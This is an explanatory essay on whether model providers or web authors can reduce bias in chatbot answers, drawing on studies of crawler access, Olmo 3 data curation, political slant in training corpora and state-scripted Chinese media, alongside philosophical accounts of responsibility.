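# Who can reduce bias in AI answers: model providers or the authors of web content

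## The argument, and how web text becomes an AI answer

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now ask them things they would once have typed into a search engine. A chatbot writes its own answer instead of listing other people's pages, as a search engine does. It draws on patterns in the text it learned from and, often, on web pages it fetches when it gets the question.

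Output bias is a systematic slant in a model's answers for or against a group, a viewpoint or a source, measured against a stated reference point. For example, a model's answers may describe men and women in different terms, lean towards one side of a political dispute, or favour some newspapers over others. Most of the underlying text comes from the web, but Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) argued in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that the power to reduce the bias lies with the companies that offer the models, rather than with web authors. Their argument depends on who does what between the web page and the answer.

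### From a web page to an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Denmark's migration policy works. The material for an answer comes from those who have written about the subject, such as a newspaper columnist, a ministry, a blogger and the volunteers who edit Wikipedia. Sadeddine and colleagues call them content creators. In their terms, the developer is the organisation that chooses the training text (the training corpus) and trains the model, and the provider is the organisation that offers the model to the public or to businesses. One company is usually both. The user is the person who asks.

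Creators decide what to write, and they have some say in who collects it. Programs called crawlers copy web pages, and a site's owner can use a public file, robots.txt, to ask particular crawlers to stay away. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the large AI companies now run separate crawlers for separate purposes. AEO and GEO refer to the trade of making websites visible in AI answers, and the authors' own company works in that trade. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training text, OAI-SearchBot to index pages for search, and ChatGPT-User to open a single page at a user's request. Anthropic divides its crawlers in the same way. A newspaper can therefore keep its articles out of the next model's training data and still let ChatGPT find and cite them. Of the 569 startup websites whose robots.txt files Mehri and colleagues could read in October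 2026, 15 disallowed at least one training crawler but allowed all the AI search crawlers.

Site owners cannot always refuse AI training separately from other uses of their pages. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists Google-Extended as a single setting that covers both training Google's models and supplying pages for their answers, and a Meta crawler that collects text for both training and indexing. Under the technical standard for robots.txt, the file's rules "are not a form of access authorization", so an owner who wants to enforce them needs a firewall or a paywall. Some news outlets block AI crawlers in order to sell access to their content. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports sites that blocked all the popular AI crawlers except one, because of a licensing agreement.

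After collecting the pages, the developer chooses, filters and weights the text and removes duplicates, a process called data curation. Commercial developers seldom publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in the United States, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step for the institute's family of open models. The institute began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes archives of the web. It removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion. The language filter matters a good deal for the question about Denmark, because it removes an article in Danish but can keep a British column on the same policy.

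Removing duplicates brought the number down to 9.7 billion. Ettinger and colleagues deleted exact copies, then near-copies that differed only in a header or footer, and then long repeated passages. So a news agency report that a hundred newspapers reprinted counts roughly once.

One classifier then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, including politics, and another gave each page a quality score. The team split each topic into 20 tiers by score, which produced 480 bins whose shares they could set separately. The quality classifier had learned from explanations and chatbot conversations as good examples and a sample of general web text as bad ones. A page about migration therefore scores well if it resembles the good examples, and nobody checks whether it is accurate or fair to both sides.

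Ettinger and colleagues decided how much of each topic to use by training many very small models, each on a different mixture, and measuring how well each one predicted the correct answers to a large set of test questions. They used the results to calculate the mixture that should do best. Science, mathematics and software have a far larger share of that mixture than they have of the web. The share given to politics depended on how much political pages helped with tests that lean heavily towards science, mathematics and code. The team also discarded low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones; in an example they give, they drop the bottom 40 percent and include the top 5 percent seven times. Web pages make up 76.1 percent of the finished corpus, academic documents 13.6 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent.

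The next stage is pretraining. Training software runs the corpus through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each next word a little better. Nobody writes down during this stage what the model should answer about Denmark. The developer has chosen the text, and the statements in it determine how likely the model is to give each answer.

Developers shape a model more deliberately in post-training. The developers of Olmo 3 first gave the model sample answers to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then rewards for answers that did well on a check. Before post-training, a model tends to continue the text of a question instead of replying to it. Afterward it replies, and the developer's choice of examples and rewards partly determines whether it gives a verdict on a policy question or a survey of opinions.

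When the user types a question, the model also receives a set of instructions, placed before the question, on what kind of answer to give and what to avoid. The user normally does not see these instructions. Sadeddine and colleagues call them the pre-prompt (the more common name is system prompt) and count them among the developer's tasks, though a provider can write them too, as can a deployer, an organisation that uses the model in its own service. For example, a public library with a chatbot on its website might tell the model to avoid party politics.

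Olmo 3 was trained on web pages collected up to December 2024, and a government may have changed its policy since. Recent chatbots deal with this through retrieval, in which the system searches for web pages that match the question and gives them to the model along with the question. The provider decides when to search, which index to use and how many pages to pass on. Creators can refuse the search crawlers as well, and users can name a page for the model to read. Often the model also makes some of these choices. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote its own search query, received up to ten results with title, text and address, and then either selected from them or searched again.

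Finally, the model generates the answer word by word from all of this. The provider may add a guardrail, a separate classifier that checks the question or the answer and blocks what it labels unsafe. The user chooses how to word the question and can ask another.

### Three kinds of slant, and what to measure them against

A user who dislikes the answer about Denmark may well call it biased, but to measure the bias, a researcher has to say what an unbiased answer would look like. This is harder for some kinds of slant than for others.

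To measure stereotypes about groups in a model's answers, someone first has to choose a standard of comparison. Sadeddine and colleagues cite a press report from 2023, several model generations ago, in which ChatGPT used words such as "expert" and "integrity" for men and "beauty" and "delight" for women. The natural test is to change only the person's sex and compare the two texts, which makes equal treatment the standard. Another possible standard is the actual makeup of the workforce. If nine in ten nurses in some country are women, a model that calls a nurse "she" nine times in ten is unbiased by the workforce standard but biased by the standard of equal treatment, and the reverse is true of a model that does so half the time.

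Political slant has no equally obvious test. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) put 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries to three families of open models, including Olmo 3. Because models' answers change with the phrasing, the researchers used 72 versions of each statement and collected 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers for each statement. They then averaged the answers into a score for each of eight policy areas, from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support. The models generally opposed restrictive migration policy, one of the eight areas, and only Pythia-12B, an older model, leaned slightly in favour.

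A score of zero on this scale means that a model agrees as often as it disagrees, but Ceron and colleagues don't treat this as neutrality. They consider real political neutrality impossible, because giving every opinion equal room might mean including defences of Nazism. They also prefer the word "stance" to "bias", because people often take a bias to be something that needs correcting. A researcher could instead compare the model with the spread of opinion among voters, though the result would depend on whether the voters were Danish or American. For the factual part of the question, such as whether arrivals fell or more refugees found work, the researcher could compare the model's answers with published research.

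A preference for certain sources is probably the hardest slant for a user to notice, because every sentence in the answer may be true. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but carried different outlets' names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. An unbiased model would treat the two stories equally, so if a model kept picking one outlet, only the name could explain it. The researchers also used real articles on 3,855 news events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers swapped the names, the models still picked right-leaning articles that carried those outlets' names. A model's choice of sources can therefore be enough to give an answer a political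 slant.

No two items in an ordinary search are identical, so Song and colleagues instead compared items that met the same requirements of the request and held the same position in the list. They used searches for products, hotels and research papers to find which sources each of 12 models favoured and which it avoided. They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When a model selected just one of the two, it chose the worse item a median of 68 percent of the time if that item came from a favoured source and the better one came from an avoided source. When the worse item came from the avoided source and the better one from the favoured source, the figure was 2 percent.

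That looks like a clear defect when the user wants a hotel, but less clearly so when the user wants news. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are undesirable, since they could also help users find good sources. A model that favors a national statistics office over an anonymous blog treats its sources unequally, but most people who ask about Danish migration would presumably want it to.

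### The argument of Sadeddine and colleagues

Sadeddine and colleagues survey 15 kinds of problem that could arise if language models replaced search engines, and bias is only one of them. SIGIR (2025), the research association whose journal published the article, lists it under "Opinion Papers". The passage on who can reduce bias is a single paragraph and reports no experiment of its own. In numbered form the argument runs like this:

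1. Slant in the training corpus passes into the model's answers.
2. Nobody can force content creators to avoid bias, and a slanted article is not necessarily bad in itself.
3. A search user who is unhappy with the first result can choose another, and such choices help the search company to improve its ranking. A chatbot gives one answer and offers no such choice.
4. Providers control both the corpus and the generation of answers.

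Conclusion: providers are the ones with the power to mitigate the bias.

The numbering is a reconstruction, and premise 1 comes from the discussion before the paragraph. For premise 4, Sadeddine and colleagues refer back to their remarks on filtering training data and add techniques that act on the answer, such as output filters and prompts designed for fairness. By the article's definitions, the developer collects the corpus, so premise 4 fits a provider that trains the model it offers. A provider that offers someone else's model can change the instructions, the retrieval and the filters, but it did not collect the corpus.

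The argument works by elimination. The candidates are creators, users and providers. Premise 2 rules out creators, premise 3 rules out users, and premise 4 adds that providers have the means. If the premises hold, they establish only what providers are able to do. Sadeddine and colleagues write that providers "have the power to mitigate" the effects of bias, which means reducing them, not eliminating them. The paper does not claim that providers have a duty to use that power, which would take a further argument.

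Different evidence bears on each premise. Premise 1 is a causal claim, so the best test is an experiment that changes the training text, keeps the rest of the training the same and compares the resulting models. Comparing existing corpora with existing models provides weaker evidence. Ceron and colleagues found that the two lean the same way, but they caution that this does not prove that changing the text would shift the model.

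Premise 2 is half factual and half moral. Whether anyone could force creators to write without bias is mostly a legal question, though researchers can also measure how slanted web text is and how much of it creators withhold. No measurement can settle whether a slanted article is bad. A newspaper editorial in favour of Denmark's policy is supposed to take a side, and someone who thinks this makes it poor training material has to argue that on conceptual grounds.

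The evidence for premise 3 comes from records of what people do. These can show how often search users skip the first result, whether their clicks are a good guide to quality, and whether chatbot users have a substitute, such as rephrasing the question or pressing a thumbs-down button.

Premise 4 needs evidence from two sets of experiments, because a company might have strong control over the training text but weak control over the answers, or the reverse. One set varies the training text, and the other varies post-training, instructions and filters. Researchers choose the conditions in both, so showing how much control providers have over the products they sell also requires evidence from audits of chatbots in public use and from incidents in which a provider's change to its model went wrong.

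## Conceptual arguments: does the power to reduce bias create a duty to do so?

Sadeddine and colleagues conclude only that providers can reduce bias in AI answers. In *The Right to Be Remembered*, Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy (2025) argue that responsibility for bias and omission lies "primarily with the vendors", because vendors choose and filter the training text, shape the answers in post-training and decide whether the user sees one answer or several. These reasons describe what vendors control, and concluding that vendors are therefore responsible requires a principle connecting control with duty, which Zhavoronkov and colleagues do not state. Legal theory and political philosophy offer several such principles, which do not all assign responsibility to the same people.

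### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

Some legal theorists would put the burden of preventing a harm on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. The idea goes back to the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), he and Hirschoff used it to argue for a form of strict liability, under which a party pays for a harm even if it took reasonable care.

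Suppose that stereotyped answers from one chatbot do $10 million of harm in a year. The company that offers the chatbot trained the model on pages from 10,000 publishers. Each publisher could pay an editor $2,000 to check its text for stereotypes, for a total of $20 million. The company could filter the same pages and retest the model for a one-time cost of $3 million. If either measure would prevent all the harm, the company is the least-cost avoider, and making the publishers do the work would cost more than the harm itself.

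Small changes to the example alter the result. If the company's filter prevented only a fifth of the harm, it would cost $3 million and save only $2 million; it breaks even at 30 percent. If seven companies each trained a model on these pages, and each model did the same harm, their filters would cost $21 million, while the publishers' $20 million would clean the text for all seven. The companies could avoid paying seven times by sharing one filtered corpus. Users can also prevent some of the harm by asking for another view, but only those who notice the slant will do so. If asking takes ten seconds, worth perhaps five cents, the cost for 100 million affected answers is $5 million.

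Who is better able to reduce bias also depends on the kind of bias. If a ministry's page gives a wrong figure for asylum arrivals, the ministry can correct it in minutes, whereas a developer would have to find the error among billions of pages.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several economic analyses in which developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders. These analyses deal with harm from AI in general, so they support the claim about biased answers only indirectly. Applying them to bias requires putting a price on the harm, and *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of work by the economist Mario Rizzo, gives a reason to doubt that anyone can. Rizzo argues that social cost has no objective measure, which makes the least-cost avoider hard for a court to identify. The $10 million in the example is a social cost of this kind. An economist might estimate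 what a stereotype costs a rejected job applicant, but hardly what it costs a country if its chatbots lean slightly against restrictive migration policy.

The principle also ignores fault. The Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, explains the principle with a factory that pollutes the air around a household. The factory's owner knows the most about the factory and has the most control over it, which is a reason to make the owner pay. But if it would be cheaper for the household to move, the household may have to, even though it was bothering nobody. A small website could be in the same position if the cheapest way to reduce a slant were to drop the site from the corpus.

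### Capacity as one ground among several

David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, uses the term "remedial responsibility" for the duty to put a bad situation right, and asks who bears it. In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, Miller (2008) warned that if a duty falls on humanity collectively, each person can pass it to someone else. A theory of responsibility therefore has to identify which people are responsible.

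The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry *Global Justice*, lists six connections that do this on Miller's account. A person or group may have to help because they are to blame for someone's condition, because it is an outcome of their choices, because they caused it in some other way, because they benefited from it, because they are able to help, or because they belong to the same community. Capacity can therefore create a duty, but so can the other five. Miller does not rank them. He wrote that "there is no algorithm" for weighing them and that people have to rely on their intuitions, as Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, reports. Miller's main concern was the duties of nations. Brooks, a philosopher at Durham University, argues that the account should not stop there and extends it to churches and professions. Extended again, to the parties behind a slanted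 answer, it gives roughly this picture:

| | Helped cause the slant? | To blame? | Benefits? | Able to reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Yes, mostly without having the model in mind | Seldom | A few, through licence fees | On their own pages |
| Developers | Yes, by choosing text and training the model | If they knew of the slant and did nothing | Yes, from sales or reputation | Before release |
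| Providers | Through instructions, retrieval and filters | If they ignored complaints or tests | Yes, from subscriptions and advertising | In every answer they serve |
| Deployers | Through their own instructions and choice of model | If they based decisions on unchecked answers | Yes, from a cheaper service | In their own service |
| Users | Sometimes, through leading questions | If they pass a slanted answer off as neutral | Yes, from quick answers | In their own conversations |

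Community adds little here, except perhaps for a public broadcaster or a national library with obligations to its own country.

A company that both trains and sells a model helped to cause the slant, earns money from the answers and can change them. Together, these connections make a better case for a duty than capacity alone. A retired programmer who has worked out a good way to remove stereotypes from models could also reduce bias, but few people would say that she must do this work unpaid.

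On Miller's account, however, remedial responsibility arises only where leaving things as they are would be morally unacceptable. A chatbot that marks down job applications from women easily meets that condition. The case is much harder to make for one that leans slightly to one side on migration.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as capacity. Miller pointed out that it combines effectiveness with the burden of acting. The strongest swimmer on a beach may also be the most frightened, and then it is not obvious that she, rather than a slightly weaker swimmer, should rescue a drowning child. *The Capacity to Aid*, a blog post (Ballivian 2019), counts only ability and opportunity, so a rescuer in work clothes has the same capacity, and the same obligation, as one in a swimsuit. For a small provider with thin profit margins, the expense of testing for bias lowers its capacity in the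 morally relevant sense on Miller's view, but on Ballivian's view it does so only if it prevents the provider from doing the work at all.

Brooks raised a different difficulty in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*: Miller's account can let those who caused a harm escape the duty to remedy it. Some people now write web pages to change the answers models give. If capacity outweighed everything else, the developer would have to correct the resulting bias, and these people would owe nothing. Miller can reply that causation and blame count too, but he has no formula for weighing them.

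### Shared responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that the search for a guilty party often misses what is wrong. Her main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) is clothing made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney had contracts with more than 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. In such a chain, each firm can point to pressure from the firm above it. Under what Young calls the liability model, a court or critic looks for a particular agent whose voluntary act caused the harm, and finding one tends to clear everyone else. She kept that model for specific wrongs, such as a factory manager breaking labour law.

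Young proposed a social connection model for harms that arise when thousands of people follow normal practice. In this model, everyone whose actions contribute to the process that causes the harm shares responsibility for changing it. The aim is more to change what happens next than to punish or compensate for past harm, and people can achieve it only by acting together.

By ruling out creators and users, Sadeddine and colleagues conclude that providers are responsible. If Young is right, this process of elimination does not work, because finding one party responsible does not absolve the others.

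Young did not think that everyone shares responsibility equally. She argued that the degree of responsibility depends partly on power over the process, and in later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she added privilege, interest and collective ability. Developers and providers have most of the power. The large ones are also privileged in Young's sense, because they can absorb the cost of change. The people whom the answers misdescribe have the greatest interest in improving them. Young held that victims share responsibility, for instance by speaking out, unless resistance would demand extraordinary sacrifices of them. Groups that already know how to organise, such as press associations and Wikipedia's editors, have collective ability. A consortium of libraries that buys a chatbot service could insist on seeing test results that no single library or user would get.

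Young's model applies to structural injustice, in which institutions together put large groups of people under threat of domination or deprivation. Stereotyped answers in hiring or lending might well contribute to such injustice. A chatbot's preference for one hotel website over another does not contribute to it, so someone who wants providers to correct that preference needs a different argument.

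### Why nobody can compel creators

Premise 2 of the argument rules out creators on the ground that nobody can force them to avoid bias. Part of the difficulty is practical. A regulator who checked one web document every second would need about 8,000 years to get through the collection that Olmo 3's developers started with. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the people who wrote training text as "myriad" and unaware of the model. Many of them write anonymously, and some are dead. Those a regulator could identify live under many legal systems, and a Danish court, for example, has little power over a blogger in Brazil.

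Practical obstacles can shrink. Ettinger and colleagues have already used software to sort billions of pages by topic and quality. A government could use similar software to flag slanted pages, though it would still have to find out who wrote them.

Forcing creators to avoid bias conflicts in principle with free expression, because a government that could make newspapers write without bias would also decide what counts as bias. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from election candidates they had criticised, which is a far milder demand than neutrality. Some governments do impose narrower duties that force some creators to avoid some kinds of bias. Libel law applies to columnists, many countries ban incitement to hatred, and British broadcasters must report the news with due impartiality.

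Partisan writing is also valuable in itself, and would be even if enforcement were perfect and free. People who read an editorial in favour of Denmark's migration policy want the best case for it, and they may learn more by then reading an opposing editorial than they would from two cautious articles. Fiction is an even clearer example. Murray-Rust and colleagues note that a corpus includes the positions of characters as well as those of authors. Nobody should want an unprejudiced novelist to stop writing convincing bigots, even though doing so adds bigoted sentences to the corpus.

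There are softer ways to influence what creators write. Developers can pay for text on subjects or from groups that are underrepresented in their corpus. Many newspapers have codes on accuracy and on keeping news separate from comment. Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires editors to represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion. But each of these reaches only part of the web, and Wikipedia is a tiny part of a corpus like Olmo 3's. When developers pay for text, they also still decide whose text to buy.

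Even if premise 2 were entirely true, creators could still have some responsibility, because people have many duties that nobody can enforce. Keeping a promise to a friend is one, and a columnist may have a duty to be fair to opponents although no court will order it. The premise is therefore more useful for deciding where regulation could work than for deciding who is responsible.

### Many hands

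When many parties share responsibility, each may try to pass it to the others. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which cites her, calls dividing liability among those who build and run AI agents "a thorny challenge", since they might point to the system's relative autonomy to absolve themselves.

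In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe how knowledge is spread along the supply chain. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how others will use it. Deployers adapt it to the settings where harm occurs, though they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know their own purposes best but may not know about weaknesses found further up the chain. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing the full burden on one party would make that party liable for things outside its knowledge and control. They would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funds their project, but the proposal would subject developers to more regulation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that a 2026 Colorado law similarly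 divides fault for certain automated discrimination between developers and deployers.

Reed and colleagues discuss AI agents that act for banks and other regulated firms. An ordinary chatbot involves fewer parties, because one company often chooses the training corpus, does the post-training, writes the instructions and serves the answer. That company can hardly claim it didn't know about its earlier decisions.

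Users still bear some responsibility. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, give the example of someone who asks for an objective analysis of why stricter migration controls improve social cohesion. The question assumes its conclusion, and a user who presents the answer as impartial is partly at fault. Germani and Spitale argue that each party's responsibility should match its influence, and that no wording of a question can fully make up for a corpus that underrepresents some perspectives or languages.

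In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal framework in which a user's own actions can limit the developer's responsibility. But they also note that product liability law already expects manufacturers to design against reasonably foreseeable misuse. Leading questions are among the easiest kinds of misuse to foresee.

### Providers that did not train their model

Many providers offer a model that somebody else trained. Some pay to use another company's model, while others download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the model's internal numbers so that anyone can run and alter it. Neither kind of provider chose the pretraining corpus, but both can use instructions, retrieval and filters to reduce bias, and those with open weights can also train the model further. Either can also switch to a different model, which may be the most effective option. The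 developer of an open-weight model has full control over it before publication and almost none afterwards, because it cannot recall the copies.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes that whoever adapts an open model for a specific purpose should be held liable first, because the adaptation creates the risk. For AI systems in continuous use, it would make developers and deployers jointly liable and require them to correct unlawful results quickly. Developers could not pass this duty down the chain by contract. Developers would escape liability only if they disclosed enough about what went into the model.

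That condition makes sense if duties depend on capacity, because disclosure gives others the capacity to reduce bias. A provider that uses Olmo 3 can look up how its developers filtered and weighted the training text, guess where a slant is likely and test for it, while a provider that rents a closed model can only test the answers. It would be unfair to expect as much from the second provider, and the developer that kept the corpus secret ought to do the work that this provider can't.

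### Is there an unbiased answer to aim for?

Murray-Rust and colleagues doubt that "reducing bias" is the right description of the task. They argue that a bias is always a deviation from some standard. When a system makes decisions, a law or a benchmark can supply an external standard, but nothing does so when people use a chatbot for conversation or writing. A neutral tone doesn't solve this problem, because neutrality is also a position.

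They prefer the term "positionality", which feminist theories of knowledge use for the position from which someone knows and speaks. The training corpus, post-training, system prompt, application and conversation each add a layer to a model's position. On this view, critics should ask where an answer comes from and who will take responsibility for it, instead of whether it is biased.

This objection is strong for political slant, and Ceron and colleagues share its main premise, that real political neutrality is impossible. It is weaker for stereotypes and preferences for certain sources. A researcher who changes only the sex of the person in a reference letter, or only the outlet's name on a news story, has supplied a standard for measuring bias, and Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that bias is measurable in such limited situations. Murray-Rust and colleagues also cite a review in which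 82 percent of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of it. That is a good reason to state the reference point every time, but not to stop using the word "bias".

If positionality replaced bias, providers would still have to declare whose text, ratings and instructions shaped the model, so that others could challenge those choices. Murray-Rust and colleagues find that most vendors keep this information obscure. But when a model writes a reference letter that praises a woman's "delight" where it would praise a man's expertise, she gains little from an explanation of how it came to write that way.

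### Who decides which slants to remove

Zhavoronkov and colleagues, who place the main responsibility on vendors, also fear vendors' power. Because a chatbot merges sources that may disagree, a few companies come to influence what people remember and what they overlook. When a company with hundreds of millions of users removes what it takes to be a slant, all of them get the same correction, whereas a newspaper that misjudges a story misleads only its own readers.

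An attempt to correct bias may itself introduce bias. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of C4, a widely used training corpus whose makers removed African-American English and LGBTQ text while trying to filter out harmful text. Providers have also introduced slants of their own by changing models already in public use.

One reply is that providers have this power whether or not anyone gives them a duty. A provider that refused to correct for bias would still have to decide which pages to collect, which languages to keep and how high a quality score to require. A duty might even restrain providers if it required them to publish what they had changed and let outsiders test the result. How much it restrains them depends on what it requires. A provider that must treat men and women alike in otherwise identical requests has little room to bring in its own politics. It has much more if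 it must be politically unbiased, because the provider, or a government that pressures it, then has to decide where the political middle lies.

Duties to reduce bias could also leave fewer companies in the market. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* acknowledges that liability would raise barriers to entry, though it cites scholars who expect the industry to produce natural monopolies anyway. In the invented example, the $3 million filter is hardest for the smallest of the seven companies to afford, and seven models with different slants might serve the public better than one carefully corrected model. Murray-Rust and colleagues point to models made openly from one standpoint, such as Te Hiku Media's Māori language models, where the Māori community governs the corpus.

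A philosopher can argue that a company has a duty to try to reduce a slant if it helped cause the slant, profits from it and can reduce it, and that creators, deployers and users keep duties of their own. How strong the company's duty is depends on empirical facts. In the invented example, the filter was worth its price only if it prevented at least 30 percent of the harm. If changing the corpus barely changes a model's answers, developers owe less at that stage, and more of the duty falls on whoever controls post-training, instructions and filters. If users regularly notice slanted answers and ask again, they can prevent more of the harm themselves than premise 3 assumes.

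## Measurements of web text and training corpora: what creators put in and what they withhold

To test premise 1, that slant in the training corpus passes into a model's answers, researchers have to measure the slant in both and find out whether the slant in the corpus caused the slant in the answers. Most measurements come from open models and public collections of web pages, because commercial developers seldom reveal their training text.

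### Political slant in six sets of training text

Ceron and colleagues first posted their study in September 2025 and have since revised it. They examined the training text of the three model families they had questioned, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose corpora do not overlap. They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main corpus of Olmo 3, and 200,000 from each of the other sets, except for one small set that they used whole. They excluded code, mathematics and documents that were not in English.

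Two language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions associated "left" with Democratic and progressive views and "right" with Republican and conservative ones, so the labels reflect American politics. The models might well label a Danish Social Democrat's defence of strict migration rules right-leaning.

| Training text | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
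|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Supervised fine-tuning data | Olmo 3, sample answers to imitate | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Olmo 3, pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

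Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every set, though at least 93 percent of each set is neutral, and most of those neutral documents have nothing to do with politics.

The true ratios may be higher than those in the table, because the classifier misses a larger share of left-leaning documents than of right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues tested it on 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. It detected 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, and when it labelled an article as slanted, it was correct about four times out of five. On 145 slanted documents from Dolma 3, it detected 89 percent of the right-leaning ones and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones.

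False alarms are harder to rule out. Six in ten of the test articles were slanted, but the classifier flagged only 6 percent of Dolma 3. If it wrongly flagged just two in every hundred neutral documents, about a third of the flagged documents would be neutral, and the ratio would depend partly on which way the classifier tends to err. The 145 documents can't be used to measure how often this happens, because none of them was neutral. The researchers also checked their result by counting pages from news outlets with a known leaning, and found the same surplus on the left. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list lean left, so that surplus is not very surprising.

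### What the correlation of 0.88 rests on

To compare the text with the models, Ceron and colleagues used another language model to label documents as supporting or opposing policies in the eight areas where they had scored the models. For each area, they subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided by the total. A corpus with 300 documents for a policy and 700 against it would score −0.4, on the same scale as the models' answers.

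Each corpus and each model therefore has eight scores. The researchers calculated the correlation between each model's scores and those of its training text, where 1 means that the two sets rise and fall together perfectly. The average across seven such pairs was 0.88. The highest correlation, 0.96, was between the fine-tuning data and the version of Olmo 3 trained on it.

These correlations are high but very uncertain, because each is based on only eight policy areas. Falcon 2's correlation is 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's is 0.66, with a range that includes zero, partly because Pythia gave many unusable answers. Pythia slightly favours restrictive migration policy, even though the Pile has the same stance on migration as the other corpora. Some of the labels are also uncertain. Two people who labelled 200 documents by hand agreed closely on environmental policy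 but only moderately on financial policy.

A model's stances could correlate strongly with those in its own training corpus even if that corpus had little influence on them. The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates with its own corpus at 0.88, it must correlate at 0.71 or more with any other corpus that similar. Ceron and colleagues therefore can't tell whether Falcon 2 would have answered differently if it had been trained on The Pile. Testing this would require a corpus that leans the other way, and none of the six sets does.

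The developers of the corpora filtered the web differently, yet the results held much the same stances. Stances on foreign policy and economic policy were about twice as strong in Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 as in the other two, but they leaned in the same direction. The slant was apparently already in the web text, and filtering for quality left most of it there. This suggests that creators are the main source of the slant. However, the developers were not trying to change the political balance, so the comparison can't show what reweighting a corpus for that purpose would do.

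The post-training data, by contrast, suggest that developers contribute to the bias. The sample of fine-tuning data contains 3,289 left-leaning documents and 523 right-leaning ones, a ratio more than three times that of Dolma 3. Their stance is significantly stronger than that of the web corpora in five of the eight policy areas. Web authors cannot be the whole explanation, because the developer chose these data. But Olmo 3 already leaned the same way politically before post-training, so the lopsided examples did not create its stances, though they may have made them firmer and more consistent. Olmo 3 is the only model with published data for every stage, so nobody knows how typical it is.

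### Text scripted by a government

People who write left-leaning and right-leaning web pages mostly act independently of each other. A government that directs its press can put the same wording in hundreds of newspapers, which gives it more influence over a corpus and makes its text easier to trace. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues followed such text through six studies, five of them about China.

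The researchers began with two collections of known origin, which they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that follow scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They compared these articles with nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set that draws on Common Crawl, and counted a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. That is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia, and 12 times the number of documents that matched Chinese Wikipedia text by the same method. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

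Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded all those sites would keep most of the matching documents. Much of the rest seems to be scripted wording that spread to other parts of the Chinese web. A match shows only that two texts share wording, not which was copied from the other. A match in CulturaX does not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on the document, let alone that the document changed an answer.

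In their second study, Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had been trained on state-coordinated media. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 Chinese words that were typical of such media, gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the model completed the phrase almost exactly. The models did so for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This text was therefore probably in their training data, but a model can memorize a slogan without its answers reflecting the view behind it.

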